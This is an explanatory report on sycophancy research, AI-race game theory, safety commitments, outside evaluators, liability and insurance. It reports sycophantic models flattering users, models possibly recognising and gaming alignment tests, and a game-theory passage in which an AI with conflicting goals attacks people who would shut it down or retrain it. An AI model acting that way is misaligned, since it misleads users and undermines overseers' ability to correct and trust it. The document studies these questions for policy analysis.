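In an international survey cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people asked what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness most often. The paper's experiments show how differently people can react in practice. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4 mini instructions for three personas: an objective one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. They also tested a default version without these instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Without that pressure, all four versions were about equally accurate on a general-knowledge test.

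In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of an AI assistant. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the default, and people also found the objective version less respectful and less trustworthy. An A/B test based on those ratings would choose the default, even though the objective version is more reliable.

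The default version already agreed with users most of the time, and adding more flattery did not significantly improve its ratings. If that holds generally, selection by approval would push models towards moderate sycophancy but put little pressure on them to go further.

Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked being contradicted or just the objective version's tone. The difference matters to developers because tone is much easier to change. They also found little sign that the more popular versions served people worse. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's help, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

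Other experiments do find harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies worsened people's judgment in personal conflicts, yet participants rated the quality of those replies about 9% higher. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories. People who talked to a model promoting a conspiracy rated it as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those whose model debunked one. Later corrections undid the effect on people's beliefs, but a rating collected straight after the conversation would have come too early to reflect that.

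Time alone may not fix the ratings, though. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, for three turns each. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. If such choices alone determined which assistants got copied, the sycophantic one would be copied about 2.4 times as often as its average rival. According to the break-even formula for inspections, developers would have to remove 58% of sycophantic assistants each round to cancel that advantage.

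In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, some used a single assistant for 12 conversations about personal matters. Those with a sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood by it and consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people with a neutral assistant did. They also became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating their satisfaction 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and they spent no less time with others.

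This is a problem for OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Over those three weeks, people remained more satisfied with the sycophantic assistant, while the harm was to their relationships, which a thumbs-up button doesn't measure. GPT-4o's most devoted users were still satisfied with it after more than a year.

The best test of whether people come to prefer honesty would let them use several assistants for weeks and then choose between them, which neither study did. The move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 was roughly such a comparison on a huge scale, but OpenAI chose the default model, so usage is weak evidence of what people preferred.

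The trend across the industry is more encouraging. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) put 60 models from 13 developers through scripted conversations in which a user insists, begs or flatters. A model failed if, for example, it abandoned a correct fact or cheered on a plan that would cost the user money. Newer models gave in less often, and the rank correlation between a model's score on a capability index and how often it gave in was between −0.64 and −0.69. Selection for approval alone would be expected to produce the opposite trend. The result doesn't establish why newer models do better, but it is consistent with developers having started to test for sycophancy and train against it.

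Some developers also measure sycophancy in real conversations. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether its model Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The company reports, in a passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, including 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The classifier doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased, so it can detect sycophancy in a popular model. But it assesses only what the model wrote. To find out whether the advice helped, a developer would have to ask people how things turned out, and for relationship advice perhaps ask their partners too.

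## Developers racing to release

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block releases with behaviour problems, even if users liked them. Keeping that promise puts OpenAI at a greater disadvantage if a rival will release a similar model anyway. Selection can therefore act on companies as well as on their models. Companies differ in how they work, for instance in whether they finish safety tests before a release, and the practices of successful companies spread when others copy them. Hendrycks expects this competition to erode safety, while others think it rewards companies for making better-behaved models.

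### A race between safe and unsafe firms

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled two firms racing through $W$ rounds of development towards a prize $B$, such as dominance of a market. In each round, a firm can either take safety precautions at a cost $c$ or skip them and move $s$ times as fast. The firms also share a small benefit $b$ from the market each round. A firm that always skips precautions has a probability $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and a firm that skips them half the time has half that probability. If someone discovers a firm's unsafe work, which can happen in any round, the firm earns nothing for that round.

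Some firms always work safely, some never do, and conditionally safe firms start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Firms tend to imitate others with higher average payoffs.

If the prize is much larger than the earnings from a single round, the payoffs are simple. Two safe firms each get half the prize after $W$ rounds. Two unsafe firms finish $s$ times sooner, but each keeps its winnings only with probability $1-p_r$. All firms therefore do better with safety when

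$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

Selection needs a higher risk before it favours safety, because an unsafe firm that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. One safe firm is more likely to convert a population of unsafe firms than the reverse only when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

Within a range of disaster probabilities, unsafe conduct spreads even though every firm would do better if all were safe. If skipping precautions makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, that range is 33% to 78%.

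One of the paper's examples has a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds, a disaster probability of 60% and a 50% chance of discovery each round. With a market benefit of 4 and a safety cost of 1, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe firm | 60.5 | 30.6 |

The first unsafe firm in a safe population earns more than its neighbours. Under the paper's imitation rule, a safe firm that compares itself with the unsafe firm copies it about 73% of the time. Once nearly every firm is unsafe, a remaining safe firm switches about 95% of the time. Firms end up earning an average of 30.6 each instead of 51.

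Conditional safety doesn't help, because one round's lead is enough to win a short race. Frequent inspections don't help much either. If inspectors caught the unsafe firm in every round, its payoff against a safe rival would fall only from 60.5 to 60, because it would still get the prize. A penalty that took away the prize as well would work much better. A 16% chance of losing everything would be enough to deter the first firm from being unsafe. But if all the other firms were already unsafe, the chance would have to exceed 94% for a firm to do better by being safe.

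Unsafe conduct spreads more easily when more firms compete, because a single unsafe firm can beat all the safe ones. With five firms in each race instead of two, unsafe conduct spreads unless the probability of disaster exceeds 94%. In very long races, the prize is worth little per round, and selection mostly favours safe firms.

The outcome also depends on the assumption that when an unsafe firm has a disaster, its safe rival doesn't get the prize. If the surviving firm could instead finish the race and take the prize, a safe firm in the example would earn 61.8 against an unsafe rival, while an unsafe firm would earn 48.6. Unsafe firms would then level off at about 42% of the population instead of taking over. So it matters a great deal whether careful companies can win the customers of a company whose product fails, and whether any customers are left after the failure.

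### Penalties, rewards and pledges

Regulation can do harm in this model, which counts only the firms' payoffs, when the risk is low. If the disaster probability in the example were 20%, two unsafe firms would earn about 20% more than two safe ones, so a rule making both safe would leave them worse off. If each disaster also cost outsiders more than about a third of the prize, the rule would be better overall. For AI that could harm millions of people, the case against regulating is much weaker than it is in the model.

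*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models penalties and rewards that firms can use on each other. In the model, a safe firm can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up another safe firm by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the firm that takes it. Strong penalties reduce unsafe conduct where it is a problem, even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. But penalties that slow the target a lot and the punisher only a little also discourage risk-taking that would benefit the firms.

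Rewards avoid that side effect, but they usually do less to reduce unsafe conduct. Safe firms do better if they accept help without giving any, so helpful firms stay rare. Large rewards can still help. If a reward speeds up the recipient by 3 units and slows the giver by 1.5, helpful firms have the advantage over unsafe ones once the disaster probability exceeds 44%, rather than 78%. But two firms that rewarded each other this way would each move at 2.5 times the normal safe speed, which seems a lot to expect from shared staff.

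*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a third version, in which firms can pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both firms make it. If a firm then breaks its pledge, the other firm or an institution such as the European Union imposes a penalty that slows it down. Nobody punishes a firm that refuses to pledge, but firms that were willing to pledge stop taking precautions when they race against it.

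This produces good results across the range of risks. When risk is low, most firms refuse to pledge and openly take risks. When it is intermediate, firms that pledge and punish cheats do best. When it is high, firms work safely without a pledge. If punishing is inefficient, some firms pledge and then cheat. The pledges work because they are conditional and breaking them brings punishment. In the earlier example, a firm that worked safely whatever its rivals did would earn 1.8 against an unsafe rival.

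### How people behave in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of the race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They paired participants for races that lasted nine rounds on average. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half steps. The player who got further won 100 points. A winner who had always played unsafe then had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

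The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held up. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Among players who were level and had last played safe themselves, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

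Copying an unsafe opponent made some sense even at 90%. Against an opponent who always played unsafe, a player could expect about 5.4 points over nine rounds by always playing safe and 6.8 by always playing unsafe. Two players who always played safe would have earned 59 each. This fits the evolutionary model, but the key results come from unplanned analyses, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and effect. The players' disasters also hurt nobody else.

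*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play the same game and extends it to more than two companies. It finds that the models adopt more extreme policies than people do, which could matter if companies let AI systems advise them on when to release.

All of these races have a single large prize, but *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that several AI products may coexist, and that companies already have reasons to cooperate on some things, such as shared safety benchmarks. It also raises the question of how users' trust and public scandals would change developers' incentives. OpenAI's rapid withdrawal of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows that bad publicity can change what developers do, at least when the fault is obvious.

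### Slowing down together or alone

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. Each firm chooses its best response to the other, whereas Han's firms imitate each other.

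In the model, a level of safety knowledge rises steadily, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Starting level with safety, the two firms do better by keeping pace with it than by both racing when

$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Here $\lambda$ is roughly the rate of disaster if both firms race, $g$ is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and $\alpha-\beta$ is how fast each firm's profits grow if both race. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, both firms do better by slowing down together once the risk of disaster reaches about 10% a year.

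Firms may not slow down even when they share an interest in doing so. At intermediate levels of risk, it can be stable for both firms to race or for both to hold back, so the outcome depends largely on what each expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced models, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival notices.

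*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by one company with a common rule. It models the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that best served the companies' joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

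If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls much less. Making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

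These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% from another group's scenario, and the benefit of delay depends on assuming that one year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If safety research made little progress without more advanced models to study, waiting would help much less. The comparison between one company and all of them is more useful than the exact probabilities.

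### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This commitment didn't depend on what its rivals did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a more flexible policy.

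Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had found the thresholds hard to apply, because its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge but slower studies hadn't established whether the models were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and governments were acting slowly on AI safety, with little progress at the US federal level. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described the highest standard of protection against theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible".

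Competition was also a reason Anthropic eased its AI safety restrictions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals and requires Anthropic to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports.

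According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new policy lets Anthropic respond more flexibly instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The objection is that a promise to pause is supposed to tie a company down. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens would tempt him, and a company is most tempted to carry on when its rivals are close.

Gan's model partly supports Anthropic's decision, because it shows that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But that restraint still achieves something, and Anthropic gave up its promise before its models reached the higher levels at which keeping it might have become expensive. Other companies now have less reason to believe any pledge that can be broken without penalty.

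The change is good evidence that competition makes burdensome commitments harder to keep, but weaker evidence that competition alone removed this one. Even a company without rivals would have struggled with ambiguous tests and a security standard that nobody could meet.

The earlier history of the policy is more encouraging. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the approach helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies copying a safety practice is the opposite of what happens in Han's dilemma zone. Anthropic also built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and some other companies adopted similar filters for biological weapons. Anthropic describes the cost of these filters as reasonable, and companies could adopt both the frameworks and the filters without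 stopping development.

### Whether competition rewards alignment

Will Rinehart argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition has improved AI's behaviour. He wrote it for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He argues that the pressure to release new models also pushes companies to build better tools for alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that holds realistic conversations with other models and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. A second model scores the results. Over 2025, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all misbehaved less on these tests while becoming more capable.

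Parikh's finding that newer models give in less often to insistent users supports the same conclusion. Boudry treats Rinehart's trend as evidence that people are domesticating AI. In his view, deception currently lowers a model's fitness because developers respond by retraining the model and selecting against deception in later releases.

The trend is real progress, but competition may not have caused it. Developers may have improved their models because their staff cared about safety, or because they feared regulation. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", although xAI faced the same competition. Boudry's argument about fitness also applies only to deception that developers notice.

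The scores may also become less informative as developers rely on them more. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as welcoming "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that developers can keep trying to improve. Developers who use that score to choose between versions favour any model that behaves well in Petri's tests, including one that recognises it is being tested. Rinehart admits that the trend may not continue in much more capable models.

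Competition could also protect users even if no single model is well aligned. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who consults several AIs with different goals. Competition between the AIs can serve the user if the user's goals are close to a weighted average of the AIs' goals. For example, if one shopping assistant favours the cheapest product and another the most durable, a buyer who wants both qualities may do well by consulting both. The condition is easier to meet when the AIs are more varied, but it can fail if they share a bias. For instance, consulting more assistants won't help a user who should end a conversation if all of them are rewarded for keeping people talking.

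### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can sometimes inspect a company's unreleased models, though customers can't. In early 2026 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR also reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research. METR (2026) later published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

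Under its new policy, Anthropic appoints the outside experts who review its risk reports. They must know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest. They read the reports with few or no redactions, then publicly assess the company's reasoning. Anthropic said in February that its current models didn't yet require such a review, but that it was running trials of the process.

Giving evaluators access to companies' internal AI models could also make restraint easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities encourage racing, so rivals have one less reason to rush if an evaluator can confirm that a company isn't secretly pulling ahead.

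Evaluators can also be subject to selection. If a company chooses its own evaluators and decides whether to reappoint them, lenient evaluators may last longer than strict ones, even if none of them ever lies. A rule that let a regulator or a group of companies choose the evaluators would weaken this pressure. Evaluators can report that a company is moving dangerously fast, but they can't slow it down unless someone acts on their findings.

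### What business customers pay for

Rinehart's argument would be much stronger if business customers chose safer systems or paid more for them, but no published study seems to have measured this while holding price and capability constant. KPMG is making Anthropic's Claude available to its entire workforce of more than 276,000 people, which suggests that Anthropic's safety work hasn't driven away large customers. Large contracts like this don't show that customers prefer safer systems, though, because KPMG could have chosen Claude for its abilities, price or support.

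Businesses have reasons to want some kinds of safety. An agent that deletes files, leaks client data or invents figures harms the company that uses it. Customers can often notice these failures and switch to another supplier, so a developer that prevents such failures may gain sales.

Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. A bank gains almost nothing from a filter that stops strangers from getting help with a biological weapon, and it may lose a little if the filter blocks a legitimate question. It also has little reason to pay for tests of whether a future model would resist shutdown, since it may never encounter that failure in its own work.

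Even when customers would benefit from checking a model, each may leave it to others. Suppose an audit costs $200,000 and saves each customer an average of $50,000 in losses. No customer would buy the audit alone, although 1,000 customers would together save $50 million. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide whether to trust a developer or check its work, and finds that weak enforcement allows unsafe developers to persist or even dominate. Customers therefore probably need someone who can check on behalf of many of them and punish unsafe developers.

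The public record includes safety measures that help sales and others that hurt them. Training a model not to deceive people can make it more useful to businesses and less dangerous to everyone else, so better scores on Petri are compatible with either a commercial or a safety motive. The weapons filters are the clearest example of a safety measure that customers have little reason to pay for. Anthropic kept them despite competition, but it could afford them. Its promise to pause could have cost it far more, and it withdrew that promise before it was tested. A clearer test would be a company delaying a model its customers wanted, to protect people who weren't its customers, while its rivals carried on. Its market share a year later would show how much business it had lost by waiting.

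## Liability, insurance and rights for AI systems

Businesses have little reason to pay to protect strangers from the AI they use, but courts can make a developer pay when its system hurts someone. Liability is a designed incentive that works mainly on developers, since lawsuits over a harmful system give its developer a reason to withdraw it and build on a safer one. Compulsory insurance could strengthen that incentive where developers couldn't pay for the harm themselves. A more radical proposal would give AI systems some legal rights, so that an AI with goals people dislike would still do better by trading with people than by fighting them.

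### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.2%. It prevents $80 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes saves the same $80 million in expected damages and will take the precaution out of self-interest.

A developer with only $2 billion in assets can't lose more than $2 billion. The precaution would save it $16 million in expected damages but costs more than that, so the developer skips it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because a court can't collect more than the firm has. In this example, the precaution pays for itself only if the firm has at least $6.25 billion in assets.

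Liability alone can also give an advantage to firms with too few assets to pay damages in full. The $2 billion firm skips the precaution and expects to lose $20 million to damages. A firm rich enough to pay in full spends $50 million on the precaution and still expects $20 million in damages, so its costs are $50 million higher.

Under negligence rules, victims have to prove that the developer was careless, so even a firm that could pay in full would take the precaution only if victims of careless firms could prove it more than half the time. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for it in *Your AI Breaks It?* by comparing AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things have to pay for the injuries they cause even if they were careful.

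Strict liability doesn't help when the harm is more than anyone could pay for. Weil says in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes of this kind. Courts would also struggle with indirect harm. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability can't sensibly make a company pay for what its rivals do when its progress leads them to be less careful.

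### Compulsory insurance and its side effects

One remedy is to require the $2 billion firm to insure itself for the full $10 billion. An insurer whose premium equalled the expected loss would charge a careless firm $100 million and a careful one $20 million. The firm would take the precaution because it would save $80 million in premiums.

An insurance discount encourages care only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. If it charges both the same, moral hazard arises because the firm saves nothing by being careful, not even the $16 million it saved without insurance. The precaution pays only if the insurer recognises a careful firm more than 62.5% of the time, or more than 82.5% if careless firms get the discount 20% of the time by looking careful.

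*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurance is likely to reduce harm on balance. Insurers can inspect firms, charge riskier ones more, refuse cover, and pay for safety research. But some have underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged policyholders to hide information and adopt safety measures only for show. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because the market does little to prevent those.

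Insurers that compete for business also face selection pressure, because a lenient insurer may attract more developers than a strict one. Trout therefore proposes a single specialised insurer for a few leading developers, covering only catastrophic risks. Ideally the developers would own it jointly, as a mutual, so each would help pay for disasters the others caused and would have a reason to check on the others. Trout doesn't expect this to happen without a government mandate, and would not let developers meet the mandate through insurers they own individually. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research.

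An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), uses nuclear power as its model. It proposes that developers of the most advanced models be strictly liable for certain disasters, with compulsory insurance and a cap on their total liability. Nobody else would be liable, which would simplify lawsuits. A cap reduces the incentive to be careful, but it makes the risk easier to insure. In the example, a $7 billion cap would still leave enough incentive, because the precaution would save $56 million.

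### Damages for near misses

Some disasters are too large for any insurer to cover. Weil proposes collecting some of the damages early, when a developer causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. Courts would add punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to reflect the larger harm the developer risked.

Suppose the same precaution also cuts the chance of a small, related accident from 10% to 2%. The precaution already saves the $2 billion firm $16 million in expectation, so the firm needs another $34 million in expected savings to make it worthwhile. Punitive damages above $425 million for the small accident would provide that, and the firm could pay them.

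This depends on near misses being fairly common. If the precaution cut their probability from 0.1% to 0.02% instead, the damages would have to exceed $42.5 billion, and the firm would again be unable to pay. Weil agrees that the scheme wouldn't work well if developers expected few near misses.

Developers could also learn to prevent the small accidents that warn of a disaster without preventing the disaster. Suppose a $10 million fix stops the same share of small accidents as the $50 million precaution but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 1%. With punitive damages of $425 million, the fix saves the firm $34 million, which makes it a much better bargain. Like the penalty on Gemini's written reasoning, the damages would then remove a visible sign of danger but leave the danger. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and suggests basing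 the damages largely on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. This rule is sensible, but a court would have to estimate the link for a disaster that has never happened.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that the damages Weil proposes would be unprecedented, might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, and would send developers an unclear signal about what to fix. It proposes instead that the government insure developers against the largest risks and charge each one according to its risk. Developers would then know the cost of carelessness before an accident. The government would need to measure each developer's risk, though, and it couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction either.

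Weil has since combined these approaches. A talk announcement from Harvard College (2026) lists strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union is about to make it much easier to sue over harmful software. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive counts software, including cloud software, as a product and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. They can ask a court to make the company disclose evidence, and if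 the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective.

According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), courts judging whether a product is defective will consider its ability to keep learning after release. Companies may also be liable for medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for chatbots.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a business whose AI agent deletes its records has to rely on its contract or on other laws. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product can still be liable, but someone who releases a dangerous model as a hobby may not be. The directive also does not require developers to carry insurance, so it leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

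National governments have been slow to implement the revised EU Product Liability Directive. By June, only Hungary had adopted its law and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that the country had still not published a draft.

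In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims whose claims depend on proving fault, but it formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) links the withdrawal to a wider concern about over-regulation. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to bring software and AI under strict product liability, but any change in the law is at least a year away.

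The United States relies mainly on state law, under which victims usually have to prove negligence. Since January 2026, a company that develops, modifies or uses AI can't avoid liability in California by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Avoiding a fine of that size wouldn't justify spending $50 million on the precaution, although the reports could give victims useful evidence. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules.

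### What insurers will cover

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from autumn 2026, says that insurers specialising in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re offers cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. The head of one AI insurer said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist. A $50 million policy gives developers almost no reason to prevent a catastrophe. In the example, the precaution would reduce expected claims on the policy by only $400,000.

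AI failures are hard to insure partly because they can happen all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $50 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $500 million and will almost never pay more than $1 billion. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and a failure would hit them all at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $50 billion. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer could go bankrupt. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims caused by a flaw in a widely used model.

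Most businesses that use AI still depend on policies that don't mention it. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under this "silent" cover. Insurers have begun to withdraw it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, and the other two each exclude part of that range. Verisk is considering a further exclusion for AI agents. The insurer WR Berkley has proposed refusing claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

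An exclusion can make a business more careful, because the business has to bear the loss itself. But if it can't afford the loss, it is judgment-proof, like the developer in the example, and its victims go unpaid.

Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI, and they can require safer behaviour in return. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests models for weaknesses before agreeing to insure them and checks whether the customer follows international standards for managing risk. Armilla refuses to cover medical diagnosis and mental health applications. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized US businesses a policy for agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

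These tests serve as a kind of certification, because a policy shows customers and investors that an outsider has examined the system and is willing to risk money on it. That is a better signal than a certificate from someone who loses nothing by being wrong. But the insurer loses money only on harms the policy covers, so it has no financial reason to check whether a model would resist shutdown in ten years' time, or whether its worst failures would cost far more than the policy limit.

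Insurance can also discourage people from reporting problems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers could strengthen the voluntary safety agreement that companies signed in September. If staff reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some cases refuse to cover executives who were later sued over it. This would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to prevent staff from putting it in writing.

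### Boilers and fuel tanks

Steam boilers are the usual example of insurance making a technology safer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected boilers as a condition of insuring them. Boiler explosions eventually became rare in the United States, but it's hard to say how much of this was due to insurance, because manufacturers also switched from iron to steel, states passed inspection laws, and engineers agreed on a national code in the 1910s. Comparing insured boilers with uninsured ones wouldn't settle the question, because an insurer that turned away dangerous boilers would have a better record even if it never made one safer.

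Underground fuel tanks provide a better test. US petrol stations must show they can pay to clean up leaks, and many states set up public funds to help them. Michigan wound down its fund in the 1990s, and station owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), the economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated that this switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, mainly because owners closed or replaced risky tanks.

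This is good evidence that insurance can reduce accidents when prices reflect risk. But an insurer can easily find out a tank's age and type, and can learn from thousands of past leaks. AI insurers are in a similar position with common mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing a discount, but they have no comparable record of catastrophes, which are the harms that liability handles worst.

### Salib and Goldstein's conflict game

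Liability gives developers a reason to control their systems, but it may not influence an AI that has its own goals and can resist control. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that such AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already do. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

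The argument starts with a game between "people" and "AI", each treated as a single player. The AI's goals partly conflict with people's, it can reason about what people will do, and it is powerful enough to threaten people but not to defeat them easily. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals. The payoffs in the game are illustrative.

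| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does, so people and the AI both attack and get 1,000 each, instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with further punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

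A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose a successful attack is worth 5,000, and people can still make the AI work for them but have to treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000.

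Contracts can increase the two sides' total payoff. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side, for instance when an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. Courts can enforce contracts of this size, though they couldn't enforce a promise not to overthrow the government that runs the courts. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

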